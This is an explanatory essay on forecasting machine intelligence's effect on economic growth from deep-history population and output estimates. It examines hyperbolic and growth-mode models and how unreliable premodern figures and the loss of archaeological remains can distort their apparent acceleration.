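# Objections to forecasting the effects of machine intelligence from deep history

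## How deep history is used to forecast the effects of machine intelligence

Deep history is the human past over thousands to millions of years, most of it before written records. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the last two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reported that the global birth rate was slightly below half its 1960 level.

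Later writers have used the same method to forecast the effect of machine intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the work, including research, that now needs people. Most of them track gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their simplest claim is that the growth of the world economy has sped up enormously more than once, and that machine intelligence would speed it up again. Some also give dates and growth rates for the next change.

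### Growth rates and the growth equation

A growth rate is the proportional increase per year. The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at that rate, which is about 70 divided by the rate in per cent. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 0.1 per cent doubles in about 700. Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate, so the doubling time is also constant. It can be slow, as in a population that grows by 0.01 per cent every year.

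Human numbers seem not to have grown like that. The economist Michael Kremer collected estimates reaching back a million years, and in the table that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, printed, population grows by about 0.0003 per cent a year at the start, 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1700 and 2 per cent in the 1960s. The corresponding doubling times are roughly 230,000 years, 2,000 years, 200 years and 35 years. Growth whose rate rises with the size already reached is hyperbolic, and one short equation covers both kinds:

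g = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the thing that grows (people or output), g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate does not depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates that B is 0.55 for gross world product since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half.

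If B is above zero, y becomes infinite at a finite date. When y grows according to this equation, 1/y^B falls by the same amount, s × B, every year, so it must eventually reach zero, at which point y is infinite. If today's growth rate is g, this happens in 1/(B × g) years. At 3 per cent growth, that is about 33 years if B = 1 and about 61 years if B = 0.55.

The table shows an economy that starts out growing at 3 per cent a year. Its middle row uses a threshold from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), which defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 per cent a year.

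| Starting at 3 per cent a year | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the first three doublings | 23, 23 and 23 years | 19, 13 and 9 years | 17, 8 and 4 years |
| Growth passes 30 per cent a year | never | after about 55 years | after 30 years |
| Size becomes infinite | never | after about 61 years | after 33 years |

Infinitely many doublings fit into the 33 years in the last column because each takes half as long as the one before, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. Explosive growth, the outcome forecasters care about, arrives a few years before the mathematical infinity, when nine tenths of the 33 years have passed.

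Roodman's median date for infinity is 2047, much sooner than 61 years from now. That date depends on the size of the economy in 2019. At that size, his fitted curve gives growth of roughly 6.5 per cent a year (using the formula above and working backwards from 2047). But actual gross world product had taken 19 years to double, which means growth of less than 4 per cent a year.

### One continuous acceleration

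The equation describes a pattern and leaves open why anything should follow it. Kremer proposed a mechanism with two parts.

The first is the Malthusian economy, one in which extra output turns into more people and not into higher living standards. A better plough raises the harvest, families who eat better raise more children, and the additional mouths bring food per head back to where it began. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set out the same hypothesis for the whole pre-industrial era: better technology raised incomes only for a time, and what it left behind was a larger population that was not significantly richer. In such an economy population tracks technology. (It also follows that a historian who knows the number of people can make a fair guess at total output, which is how most of the long output series came about.)

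The second part of Kremer's argument is that any number of people can use the same idea. Two farmers can't plough with the same ox at once, but they can use the same method of ploughing, and inventing the method takes the same effort however many farmers use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of them, so technology improves twice as fast.

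To combine the two, let output be A × p^a, where A is the level of technology, p is population, a is a number below 1, and land is fixed. Output per head is then A × p^(a−1), which falls as population grows. In a Malthusian economy output per head returns to subsistence, so population must grow at 1/(1−a) times the rate at which technology improves. With Kremer's generous figure of one third for land's share of output, 1/(1−a) is 3, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Since the rate at which technology improves is proportional to population, the growth rate of population is too, which gives the growth equation with B = 1.

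The exponent depends on how inventions build on each other. In Kremer's first model, each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. He also considered a variant, following the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed amount. Growth then rises with population to the power of about two thirds. It accelerates more slowly than in the first model, but B is still well above zero and the curve still goes to infinity.

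Roodman extended this line of thought from population to output in work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the plain-language companion to his technical paper, uses an example to show where the acceleration comes from. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over the first generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, and each input grows from 2 units to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth would not accelerate in this way if technology stood still or improved at a rate fixed from outside the economy.

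Standard growth theory avoids the spiral by fixing that rate from outside the model. In models descended from Robert Solow's work of the 1950s, technology and the labour force grow at constant rates that the model does not explain, so the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only when the modeller builds it in. Once output can feed back into every input, including technology, the system either accelerates or decays.

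When Roodman plots output since 10,000 BC on suitably stretched axes, the farming and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a nearly straight line. The characteristic claim of this family of arguments is that one process has been at work for the whole period, and that the great revolutions are stretches when it ran somewhat ahead of its trend. Roodman treats his model's projection of infinite output as a sign of direction rather than a literal forecast, and thinks a model of this kind becomes less accurate as it approaches conditions nobody has observed.

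### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different shape to similar figures. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (first drafted as Hanson 1998 and usually cited in its revised form, Hanson 2000) describes growth that holds at a steady rate for a very long time, then changes to a much faster steady rate and holds there. A growth mode is a long period with one typical growth rate, such as foraging, farming or industry. Doubling times were hundreds of thousands of years under foraging and most of a millennium under farming, and are years under industry.

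Hanson explains how an economy made of steadily growing parts can speed up sharply by picturing a small new sector growing at its own rate inside a large old one. Suppose the old sector is a thousand times the size of the new one and grows at 0.1 per cent a year, while the new one grows at 3 per cent. After a century, the new sector still makes up less than 2 per cent of the economy, which grows at about 0.15 per cent. After about 240 years, the two sectors are equal in size and the economy grows at 1.55 per cent. A century later, the new sector makes up nearly the whole economy. Total growth therefore changes very little for several generations and then rises sharply. Hanson's mathematics also allows for old and new sectors that help each other grow, which makes the change slower, or that compete for the same land and labour, which makes it more abrupt.

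The simplest explanation Hanson considers for why the faster mode did not come earlier is that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant, a larger economy makes more attempts at finding a new mode and so finds one sooner.

Hanson can't forecast the next growth mode by extending the current one, as a forecaster can with a hyperbola, because a mode contains no information about its successor. He has to assume instead that the next change will resemble the earlier ones in how much the economy grows beforehand and how many times faster it grows afterwards. On that assumption, he expected a new mode within about a century, with output doubling in weeks.

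The two families are more alike than they look. Roodman notes that an unending series of ever faster modes would be faster-than-exponential growth. Holden Karnofsky, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, compares their forecasts in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog, Cold Takes. He finds them similar, since both lead to a dramatic acceleration this century and run into physical limits not very long after.

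### Where machine intelligence comes in

Nothing in a series of population or output figures mentions computers. Each family therefore needs a further step, and they take different ones.

In the continuous account, machine intelligence could restore a feedback loop that has broken. Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, describes the loop as more ideas, more output, more people, more ideas. He says that around 1880 richer societies began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth at the economic frontier settled at a roughly constant rate. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, and an economy can build more of them as it grows richer, then more output would again lead to more ideas. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, a popular essay on von Foerster's forecast, similarly argues that population growth used to supply the researchers and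 that AI might let societies buy them. Roodman also names AI as the most plausible channel for another economic explosion, if the long-run pattern holds.

Machine intelligence is a candidate for the next mode in Hanson's sequence. Hanson estimates the next mode's speed and timing from the earlier changes, without relying on any particular technology. He then asks what could make an economy grow that fast, and points to computers. Their hardware had been doubling in performance every year or two for decades, and they might come to substitute for most human labour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses Hanson's modes in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the dangers of machine intelligence to a wide readership. He uses them to make readers less sure that present growth rates are normal, and adds that his case for taking machine intelligence seriously does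 not need to rest on extrapolated growth curves.

People use these arguments either to predict the date, speed or probability of a change, or to defend such predictions against the charge that they are implausible. The two uses call for different amounts of evidence. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world, because the answer affected what it should fund. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a probability of about 80 per cent by 2100 for AI that pushes the growth of gross world product to some 20 or 30 per cent a year. Such a forecast looks absurd to many economists, since output per head in the leading economies has grown by around 2 per cent a year for a century and a half. Davidson examined whether economics gave good grounds for dismissing Cotra's estimate. He concluded that it did not, and that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from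 certain. On his blog, Karnofsky likewise uses the historical record to argue against the view that forecasts of great change need especially strong evidence because growth has always been steady.

Davidson gives a second argument that does not rely on deep history. Economists built many of their growth models to explain the steady growth of the last century. Changing one assumption, so that machines replace labour almost completely, typically makes these models produce explosive growth too, because the number of workers no longer limits how fast capital can grow. This argument depends on the models, so objections to the historical argument do not affect it, even if every figure from before 1800 turns out to be worthless.

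Arguments from human evolution are a separate kind, though they often appear in the same discussions. One is that natural selection produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce something comparable. This bears on whether and when machine intelligence will arrive. Another compares humans with chimpanzees. A few million years and a modest enlargement of the brain separate the two from their common ancestor, yet only humans build cities. Some infer from this that a small further improvement in a machine's design could greatly increase what it can do. Hanson includes evolution in the growth record itself. He lists the slow enlargement of animal brains over some 550 million years, during which the size of the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years, as a reference mode before the human ones, while granting that brain size does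 not translate directly into economic product.

### The argument in six premises

The following argument lists what a forecaster has to believe to draw a conclusion about machine intelligence from a record of the distant past. No single author sets it out in this form.

1. **The figures are good enough.** Estimates of population and output over thousands of years come close enough to the truth that the shape of the curve reflects what happened, and not the assumptions scholars made when they filled the gaps.
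2. **What we see is a fair sample.** The events that left traces, and that historians chose to count, are typical of those that occurred. The same goes for human history as a whole, although only a history that produced observers could have anyone to study it.
3. **The figures show one particular pattern.** They fit a hyperbola, or a sequence of growth modes, clearly better than they fit other curves with different futures.
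4. **There are enough cases to project it.** The past contains enough accelerations, sufficiently alike, to support an estimate of when the next will come and how large it will be.
5. **Its causes still operate.** Whatever made growth speed up in the past is at work today, or machine intelligence would set it going again.
6. **Machine intelligence is the next case.** It belongs with farming and industry in one reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and does not belong with the many inventions that left the growth rate of the world economy about where it was.

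The conclusion is that machine intelligence will probably raise the world economy's growth rate again, by a factor similar to those of the earlier rises, and so bring explosive growth, perhaps within this century.

Few of the arguments above rely equally on all six premises. Roodman's extrapolation depends heavily on the third, since a different curve through the same points gives a different future. Hanson's depends on the fourth, because he estimates the size of the next jump from the sizes of the previous ones. Davidson also offers a much more modest version, which he calls an ignorance perspective. It holds that growth has risen a great deal over history, that nobody fully understands why, and that it would therefore be strange to rule out another rise. This version doesn't require a particular curve or a date. It supports a weaker conclusion, that explosive growth deserves some probability,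 and gives little indication of how much.

Forecasters who expect no explosion in growth also extrapolate from the past. According to Roodman, they usually reason that population growth will slow or stop by 2100 and that poorer countries will finish catching up. Since output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, they conclude that world economic growth should settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. Their forecasts also depend on accurate figures, a real pattern in those figures, and causes that continue to operate. They use two centuries of data, while the other forecasters use ten thousand years or more, and they assume that machine intelligence will resemble electricity or the computer, neither of which raised growth in the most advanced economies much above its usual rate.

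## How reliable premodern population and output figures are

Most countries held no modern census before the nineteenth century, and nobody measured the output of the premodern world. The first premise, that the figures are good enough, is therefore about numbers that scholars estimated, copied from one another or imputed (calculated from an assumption or a model because no measurement exists). Scholars derived most of the long output series from population figures, so an error in population produces an error in output.

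### Where the numbers come from

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023), a survey of the available datasets, traces Kremer's population series to three sources. A few figures for dates before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Most of the later ones come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). From 1920 on, Kremer uses United Nations figures.

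In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the economist J. Bradford De Long multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per head to produce a series of world output covering a million years. Hanson fitted his growth modes to this series with a few changes. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman places his own work in this line of research, points out that ancient China and Rome conducted censuses, and cites McEvedy and Jones.

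Most of the other series derive from the same atlas, so they are not independent checks on it. Newberry found that HYDE, a widely used historical database, is nearly identical to the atlas apart from better figures for the twentieth century and some regional additions. Angus Maddison, whose tables of historical income are the standard source for economists, used the atlas to fill gaps and drew on it heavily for the years before 1500. McEvedy and Jones had in turn relied on estimates from decades earlier. De Long noticed how closely the published series agree and warned that their agreement does not make them correct.

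Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, attribute the consensus on even the post-1650 population figures largely to Walter Willcox. He particularly wanted to show that European expansion had affected population worldwide in the seventeenth century, and they think this aim probably affected his estimates.

Population figures for most of the farming era rest on very little evidence. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) reviews the datasets to see whether they support hyperbolic growth. It reports that, as far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. They put the world's population at 7 million in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC, roughly doubling every thousand years, as one would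 expect from a rule of thumb. De Long's table has eleven entries between 10,000 and 400 BC. Fitting a curve to them treats them as eleven observations, although most may come from a single guess.

De Long mentions one dissenter from the consensus, Blaxter, who estimated the population in 5000 BC at about eight times the usual figure, or some 40 million compared with Kremer's 5 million. On Kremer's figures, growth averages 0.004 per cent a year from 10,000 to 5000 BC and 0.071 per cent from then to AD 1. Using 40 million for 5000 BC changes those averages to 0.046 per cent and 0.029 per cent. Blaxter may well be wrong, but changing this one estimate turns a sixteenfold acceleration into a slowdown.

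### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

The Yale economist Timothy Guinnane gives the fullest criticism of the atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He stresses that McEvedy and Jones were frank about what they were doing. They wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They admitted to having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to calculate from for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they printed populations for both.

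Guinnane infers McEvedy and Jones's methods from their text and numbers. Where a country had an early census, they could work backwards from it. Historians have done this well for England, where they could reconstruct births and deaths back to 1541, but few other places have such records. Elsewhere McEvedy and Jones used a neighbour's figures. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and they gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. More than a third of the countries in the atlas grow by the same proportion between AD 1 and 1000. In other cases they decided what sort of economy a region had and assigned it the population density such an economy might support.

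That last method makes the figures poor evidence about economic growth. Maddison preferred the atlas to older estimates for Africa because it assumed a more dynamic process of growth there, but Guinnane objects that neither Maddison nor the atlas offers independent evidence about the African economy. An economist who uses these populations to infer how African output grew is relying on McEvedy and Jones's opinion of that output.

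Guinnane wrote mainly about studies that compare countries, and some of his objections, such as the one about rounding, matter less for a world total. In the atlas, Portugal's population grows by 39 per cent in the fifteenth century. Guinnane calculates that with rounding alone the true figure could be anywhere from 19 to 58 per cent, but Portugal hardly affects the world total. Estimates for North America north of Mexico before European contact once ran from 1.2 to 18 million, a gap of only about 4 per cent of the atlas's world population in 1500.

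However, errors in the estimates for individual countries cancel out in a total only if they are independent. When the compilers give dozens of countries the same growth rate, a mistake in that rate shifts all their estimates in the same direction. One of Guinnane's findings also concerns the world total itself, at the date where it matters most.

### The population of the world in AD 1

To see whether growth was already speeding up before the modern era, take three of Kremer's figures: 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average growth rate over a period is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two populations, divided by the number of years:

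- 10,000 BC to AD 1: ln(170/4) / 10,000 = 0.037 per cent a year
- AD 1 to 1500: ln(425/170) / 1,500 = 0.061 per cent a year

The growth rate rises by almost two thirds, as hyperbolic growth requires. But if the world had 1.5 times as many people in AD 1, or 255 million, the first rate would be 0.042 per cent and the second 0.034 per cent, so the growth rate would fall. A smaller error would be enough to remove the acceleration, since the two rates are equal at about 231 million.

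The comparison is fragile because the middle figure ends the first period and begins the second. Raising it adds growth to the first period and takes the same amount from the second. The second period is less than a sixth as long, so its annual rate changes much more.

Published population estimates differ by more than this. The main estimates for AD 1 listed by the U.S. Census Bureau range from 170 to 400 million. Kremer used the lowest, which is from McEvedy and Jones. The table below shows the calculation repeated with other demographers' figures for AD 1 and 1500, keeping 4 million for 10,000 BC. Durand gave ranges, so the table uses their midpoints.

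| Estimate | AD 1 (millions) | 1500 (millions) | Growth to AD 1 (% a year) | Growth from AD 1 to 1500 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 425 | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| Biraben | 255 | 460 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Durand | 300 | 490 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| United Nations, 1999 | 300 | 500 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

Only the first row shows growth speeding up. The difference comes mostly from the first thousand years AD, when McEvedy and Jones estimate that world population grew from 170 to 265 million. Biraben estimates 255 million at the start of that millennium and 254 million at the end, and the United Nations estimates 300 and 310 million.

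McEvedy and Jones wrote that they chose a low total for AD 1, about 100 million below the total for AD 1000, because it fits better on the exponentially rising curve that, they said, everyone agrees on. Guinnane points out that they were choosing the data to suit the curve. He cites Caldwell and Schindlmayr, who called this a dangerous circularity, and Biraben, who dismissed the atlas's figures for the same reason. McEvedy and Jones had an exponential curve in mind, so they weren't deliberately producing a hyperbolic one. But later writers used their figure to infer the curve's shape, even though it had been chosen to fit a smooth curve.

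None of this shows that 170 million is wrong. Newberry compared six datasets and still prefers the atlas and its descendant HYDE, because the others explain their sources even less or have worse faults. Biraben described collating published figures, drawing a curve through them and extending it into the past. A forecaster therefore has no better series to switch to, and can't treat the disagreement as random error around a well-established central estimate.

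### How De Long calculated incomes before 1820

An output series requires income per head as well as population. De Long had no worldwide measurements of income per head for years before 1820, so he calculated it.

1. He plotted Maddison's estimates of world income per head since 1820 against the growth rate of world population. Until the Second World War the two rose together. An extra percentage point of population growth a year went with an extra $1,165 of income per head, at 1990 prices.
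2. He interpreted that line as a Malthusian relationship, in which population grows faster the further income stands above subsistence.
3. He applied the line in reverse. Taking the growth rate of population at each earlier date from Kremer's series, he read off the income that would go with it. His earliest entries, from times when population barely grew, come to about $340 before a further adjustment. On the same line, population growth of 0.1 per cent a year would add some $117.
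4. He multiplied income per head by population to get world output.

Output is P × (c + k × n), where P is population, n is its growth rate, c is income per head when population stands still, and k is the slope of the line. P and n both come from Kremer's table, so before 1820 the output series adds no information about production to the population series. If n rises with P, as Kremer reported, then income per head rises too, and output must accelerate more than population. A curve fitted to De Long's output figures partly recovers the line he drew through data from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

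The effect is visible in De Long's figures. Population growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year in the period before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent in the fifteen centuries after it, while output growth rises more, from 0.039 to 0.077 per cent. Suppose again that there were 255 million people in AD 1, and leave De Long's incomes unchanged. Population growth then slows, but output growth still rises, from 0.043 to 0.050 per cent. A careful user would recalculate the incomes as well, but the example shows that the income estimates can produce an acceleration by themselves.

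De Long's Malthusian assumption explains little of the long-run shape of his output series. Before 1500, his estimates of income per person stay between about $330 and $530, while population grows a hundredfold from 10,000 BC, so the shape depends mostly on the guesses about population. The assumption is a bigger problem for tests of theory. Kremer's explanation of accelerating growth assumes a Malthusian economy, and a series that De Long calculated on the same assumption can't count as evidence that the economy was Malthusian.

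De Long acknowledged this in Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP*, writing that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring poverty from slow population growth. He added a partial check from skeletons, which suggest severe and lasting poverty. Adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches before agriculture and today. This evidence supports the general level of his income estimates, but gives less support to their rises and falls, since he reports no consistent trend in heights between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. A forecaster might therefore prefer his alternative series, which holds income per person constant before 1500, so that output up to 1500 is population multiplied by a fixed number.

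De Long's preferred series, the one Hanson used, contains another assumption that affects the industrial era. Maddison's method values past production at recent prices and does not account for the benefit of new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three quarters of spending in his day went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by about four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. Average output growth from 1800 to 1990 is 2.7 per cent a year with the adjustment and 2.0 per cent without it. Adjusting for new goods is reasonable, since nobody in 1800 could buy a refrigerator at any price, but the series makes no such allowance for the new goods that farming and the crafts brought, such as bread, iron tools and printed books. The adjustment therefore widens the gap between growth in the industrial era and growth before it.

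### Two estimates for the whole of foraging

Hanson distrusted the oldest part of De Long's series, which he described as forty-year-old speculation from a single source. He replaced Deevey's three figures with two from more recent work, much of it genetic. These put the population at about 10,000 around two million BC and about half a million sometime between one million and 500,000 BC. He entered the second figure at 750,000 BC.

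Those two numbers, together with the 4 million people of 10,000 BC, are the evidence for a foraging mode with one steady growth rate. From 10,000 people to 4 million is about 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years, which is the doubling time Hanson reports for his simpler model. The middle figure has to show that the rate was steady, and it does so only because of where he put it:

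| Date given to the half million | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 177,000 years | 330,000 years |
| 750,000 BC | 221,000 years | 247,000 years |
| 500,000 BC | 266,000 years | 163,000 years |

All three dates are consistent with the source, but growth over the foraging period slows by almost half with the earliest date, speeds up by more than half with the latest, and looks exponential with the midpoint.

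Deevey's three figures instead imply that growth accelerated continuously. He put the population at 125,000 in one million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. With McEvedy and Jones's 4 million for 10,000 BC added at the end, the doubling times are 233,000, 158,000 and 58,000 years. Kremer kept Deevey's guesses and so found that growth was accelerating long before farming, while Hanson replaced them and found a steady mode. The geneticists on whom Hanson relied said only that they could not reject exponential growth over this period, and they had so little data that they could have rejected little else.

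### Other kinds of evidence

Better evidence might come from a proxy, a surviving trace that can stand in for what nobody counted. The most popular proxy for ancient population is the radiocarbon date. Archaeologists collect dates for charcoal, bone and other remains from a region, correct for the loss of older material, and count how many fall in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains.

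Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time. If that is right, farming did not by itself make population grow faster. But Newberry cites a genetic study in which Gignoux and colleagues concluded that agriculture made population grow five times as fast as in earlier expansions of foragers. Both findings can be true, because the first compares farmers with foragers of their own time and the second compares them with much earlier foragers. Something else, perhaps a better climate after the last ice age, could have helped both farmers and foragers grow faster.

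Garfinkel considers the best-grounded datasets at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Several regional radiocarbon series show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which the archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming there. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay with him in its comments, replied that the bursts come at different times in different places, and that gradual but uneven acceleration would produce the same pattern. He also doubts that radiocarbon counts are a reliable proxy for population when people are changing how they live and what they make. Villagers with houses, hearths and pots may leave more datable material per head than mobile bands, so the count could rise at the start of farming even if the population didn't. Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that radiocarbon evidence is more or less useless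 for deciding between gradual and sudden acceleration.

Genetic estimates start from the mutations that living people carry. Researchers estimate when each mutation arose, work out how much each period contributed to the present gene pool, and use further assumptions to convert the result into a population size. Newberry judges the method not yet good enough for questions about the whole world over many millennia. Geneticists also disagree about whether the ancestors of living people went through a severe bottleneck about 900,000 years ago, as some of them claimed in 2023. That date falls between Hanson's two figures, so if the claim is right, a collapse interrupted the growth that his model treats as steady. If it is wrong, researchers can still mistake an artefact of their methods for one of the largest events in human prehistory.

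Economic historians have made real progress in estimating incomes, but mostly for recent centuries. Maddison compared countries' incomes in 1990 and projected them backwards using each country's growth rate, but small errors in growth rates produce large errors in income over a century or more. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018), in *Rebasing 'Maddison'*, therefore added direct comparisons of prices and incomes from earlier dates. The choice of method can change the results greatly. Switzerland's income per head in 1872 was 67 per cent of the American level by the new measure and more than 150 per cent by projection. Bolt and colleagues had income estimates from before 1950 for 77 countries and could add historical comparisons for 36 of them. Their data begin in Roman times, so they don't cover the first eight thousand years of farming. Newberry also found no sound way to add up the regional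 figures in the Maddison data into a world total.

Machine-learned estimates of past income extend De Long's approach to many more variables. Researchers train a program to relate income to other information in places where they have both, then use it to predict income where they have only the other information. They can test the program by leaving some known incomes out of the training and comparing its predictions with them. But all the known incomes come from fairly well-documented times and places, so accurate predictions in this test don't show that the same relationships held in 3000 BC.

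### How wrong the figures could be

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman granted that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal debate. Even so, the data may still rule out some histories. Christiano's best reply to Garfinkel was to ask how large the errors would have to be for Garfinkel's objection to hold.

Christiano takes growth from AD 1 to 1700 to have been fivefold. If growth had not sped up between 10,000 BC and 1700, the 10,000 years before AD 1 would have seen growth of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold. Applied to population, this would mean that only about 13,000 people were alive in 10,000 BC. Nobody believes that, and the population figures, though bad, are not wrong by a factor of hundreds.

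De Long's output series does grow about fivefold over those 1,700 years, but it includes the imputed incomes. Kremer's population series grows only 3.6-fold, which still implies far too much growth before AD 1, about 1,800-fold. The estimates in the Census Bureau's list range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, which allows growth of between 17-fold and 400-fold.

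The reply is much weaker if the period ends in 1500 instead of 1700. Christiano thinks it should end in 1500, since anyone who believes in two distinct revolutions has to say that the industrial one was under way by then. He conceded that if the figure for AD 1 is too low by half, growth to 1500 may have been only twofold. That would imply growth of about 100-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which he called far more plausible and which is well inside the published range. Kremer's own estimate of 2.5-fold growth implies about 450-fold, just outside that range. The case for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions therefore depends on whether the world's population grew by a factor of 2 or 2.5 between AD 1 and 1500, and existing evidence can't settle that.

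The same kind of calculation gives firmer results for longer spans. The published ranges imply that population grew by an average of 0.028 to 0.060 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.26 to 0.36 per cent a year from 1500 to 1900. Growth was therefore at least four times as fast in the later period, whichever of these estimates a forecaster chooses.

Growth must also have been slower, on average, before farming than after it. If the population had reached 10 million by 10,000 BC, the highest estimate, by growing at 0.028 per cent a year, the slowest rate in the range for the farming era, it would have started from one person only about 57,000 years earlier. Humans have existed for several times as long, so the growth rate of foraging populations must have averaged less than that. This argument needs no population figure for any date before 10,000 BC, but it doesn't show whether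 foraging populations grew slowly and steadily or went through many rapid expansions and collapses.

Garfinkel and Christiano draw different conclusions from the gap in the middle of the record. Garfinkel considers this period the most important because Kremer's theory predicts that growth rates were already rising long before industry, whereas most economic historians describe a change that began around the Industrial Revolution. He finds almost no evidence of the earlier rise. Christiano accepts that the figures from AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but says that discarding them removes only one of the data points in favour of continuous acceleration, and also removes evidence against it.

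## What survives in the record and what gets counted as an event

The second premise requires that the events we know about are a fair sample of those that occurred, which could be false even if every figure in the long series were right. Four biases can make the distant past look slower than it was. Erosion destroys old remains. Researchers measure old changes over longer intervals than recent ones, which lowers the rates they calculate. People who list great events include more events from recent times. Forecasters choose cases based on their outcomes.

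Roodman and Hanson base their curves on estimates of population and output, so a bias in lists of inventions does not affect those curves. The bias matters when someone has to choose which past events to compare with machine intelligence.

### The loss of old remains

Rivers, wind, ploughing and construction destroy archaeological sites or bury them out of reach, and older sites have been exposed to these for longer. Archaeologists would therefore find fewer remains from 10,000 years ago than from 1,000 years ago even if the same number of people had lived at both dates. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* uses this hypothetical case of a constant population as the baseline for judging real counts of radiocarbon dates.

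Archaeological sites alone can't show how many have been lost, because nobody knows how many there were to begin with. In 2009 Todd Surovell and colleagues used volcanic deposits to estimate the loss, a method Contreras and Codding describe in *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction*. An eruption leaves deposits on land, where erosion can remove them, and also sends particles into the air that settle on ice sheets. Ice cores therefore provide a count of eruptions that is unaffected by erosion on land. The further the land record falls short of the ice record at a given age, the more deposits of that age have disappeared.

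Capuzzo, Zanon and colleagues (2018), in *Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe*, give the resulting curve:

n = 5.726442 × 10^6 × (t + 2176.4)^−1.3925309

Here t is age in years and n is the number of deposits that survive from that age. The constant at the front cancels out when we compare two dates. Between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, n rises by a factor of (12,176 / 3,176)^1.39, or about 6.5. If a population stayed constant over those 9,000 years, an archaeologist who took the counts at face value would conclude that it had grown 6.5-fold. To correct for this bias, the archaeologist has to count each site from 10,000 years ago as 6.5 sites from 1,000 years ago.

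| Years ago | Surviving remains, compared with 1,000 years ago | Apparent growth of a constant population (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 3% | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 0.011 |
| 5,000 | 32% | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.044 |

The apparent growth also accelerates. It follows the growth equation exactly, with B = 1/1.39, or about 0.72, which is between Roodman's estimate for output and the value of 1 in Kremer's first model. The constant population would appear to reach infinity around AD 4126 (radiocarbon ages count back from 1950). Loss of remains can therefore imitate hyperbolic growth.

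The acceleration depends on the shape of the loss curve. On Surovell's curve, the share of remains that disappears each year falls with age, presumably because sites in exposed places are destroyed first. If the same share disappeared every year, a constant population would appear to grow exponentially, with no acceleration in its growth rate. Brown's *Everything is not yet lost* refits the volcanic data and finds that a Weibull curve, on which the rate of loss can rise or fall with age, fits them better than both constant loss and a simplified form of the power curve. The general direction of the bias is clear, but its exact shape is still uncertain.

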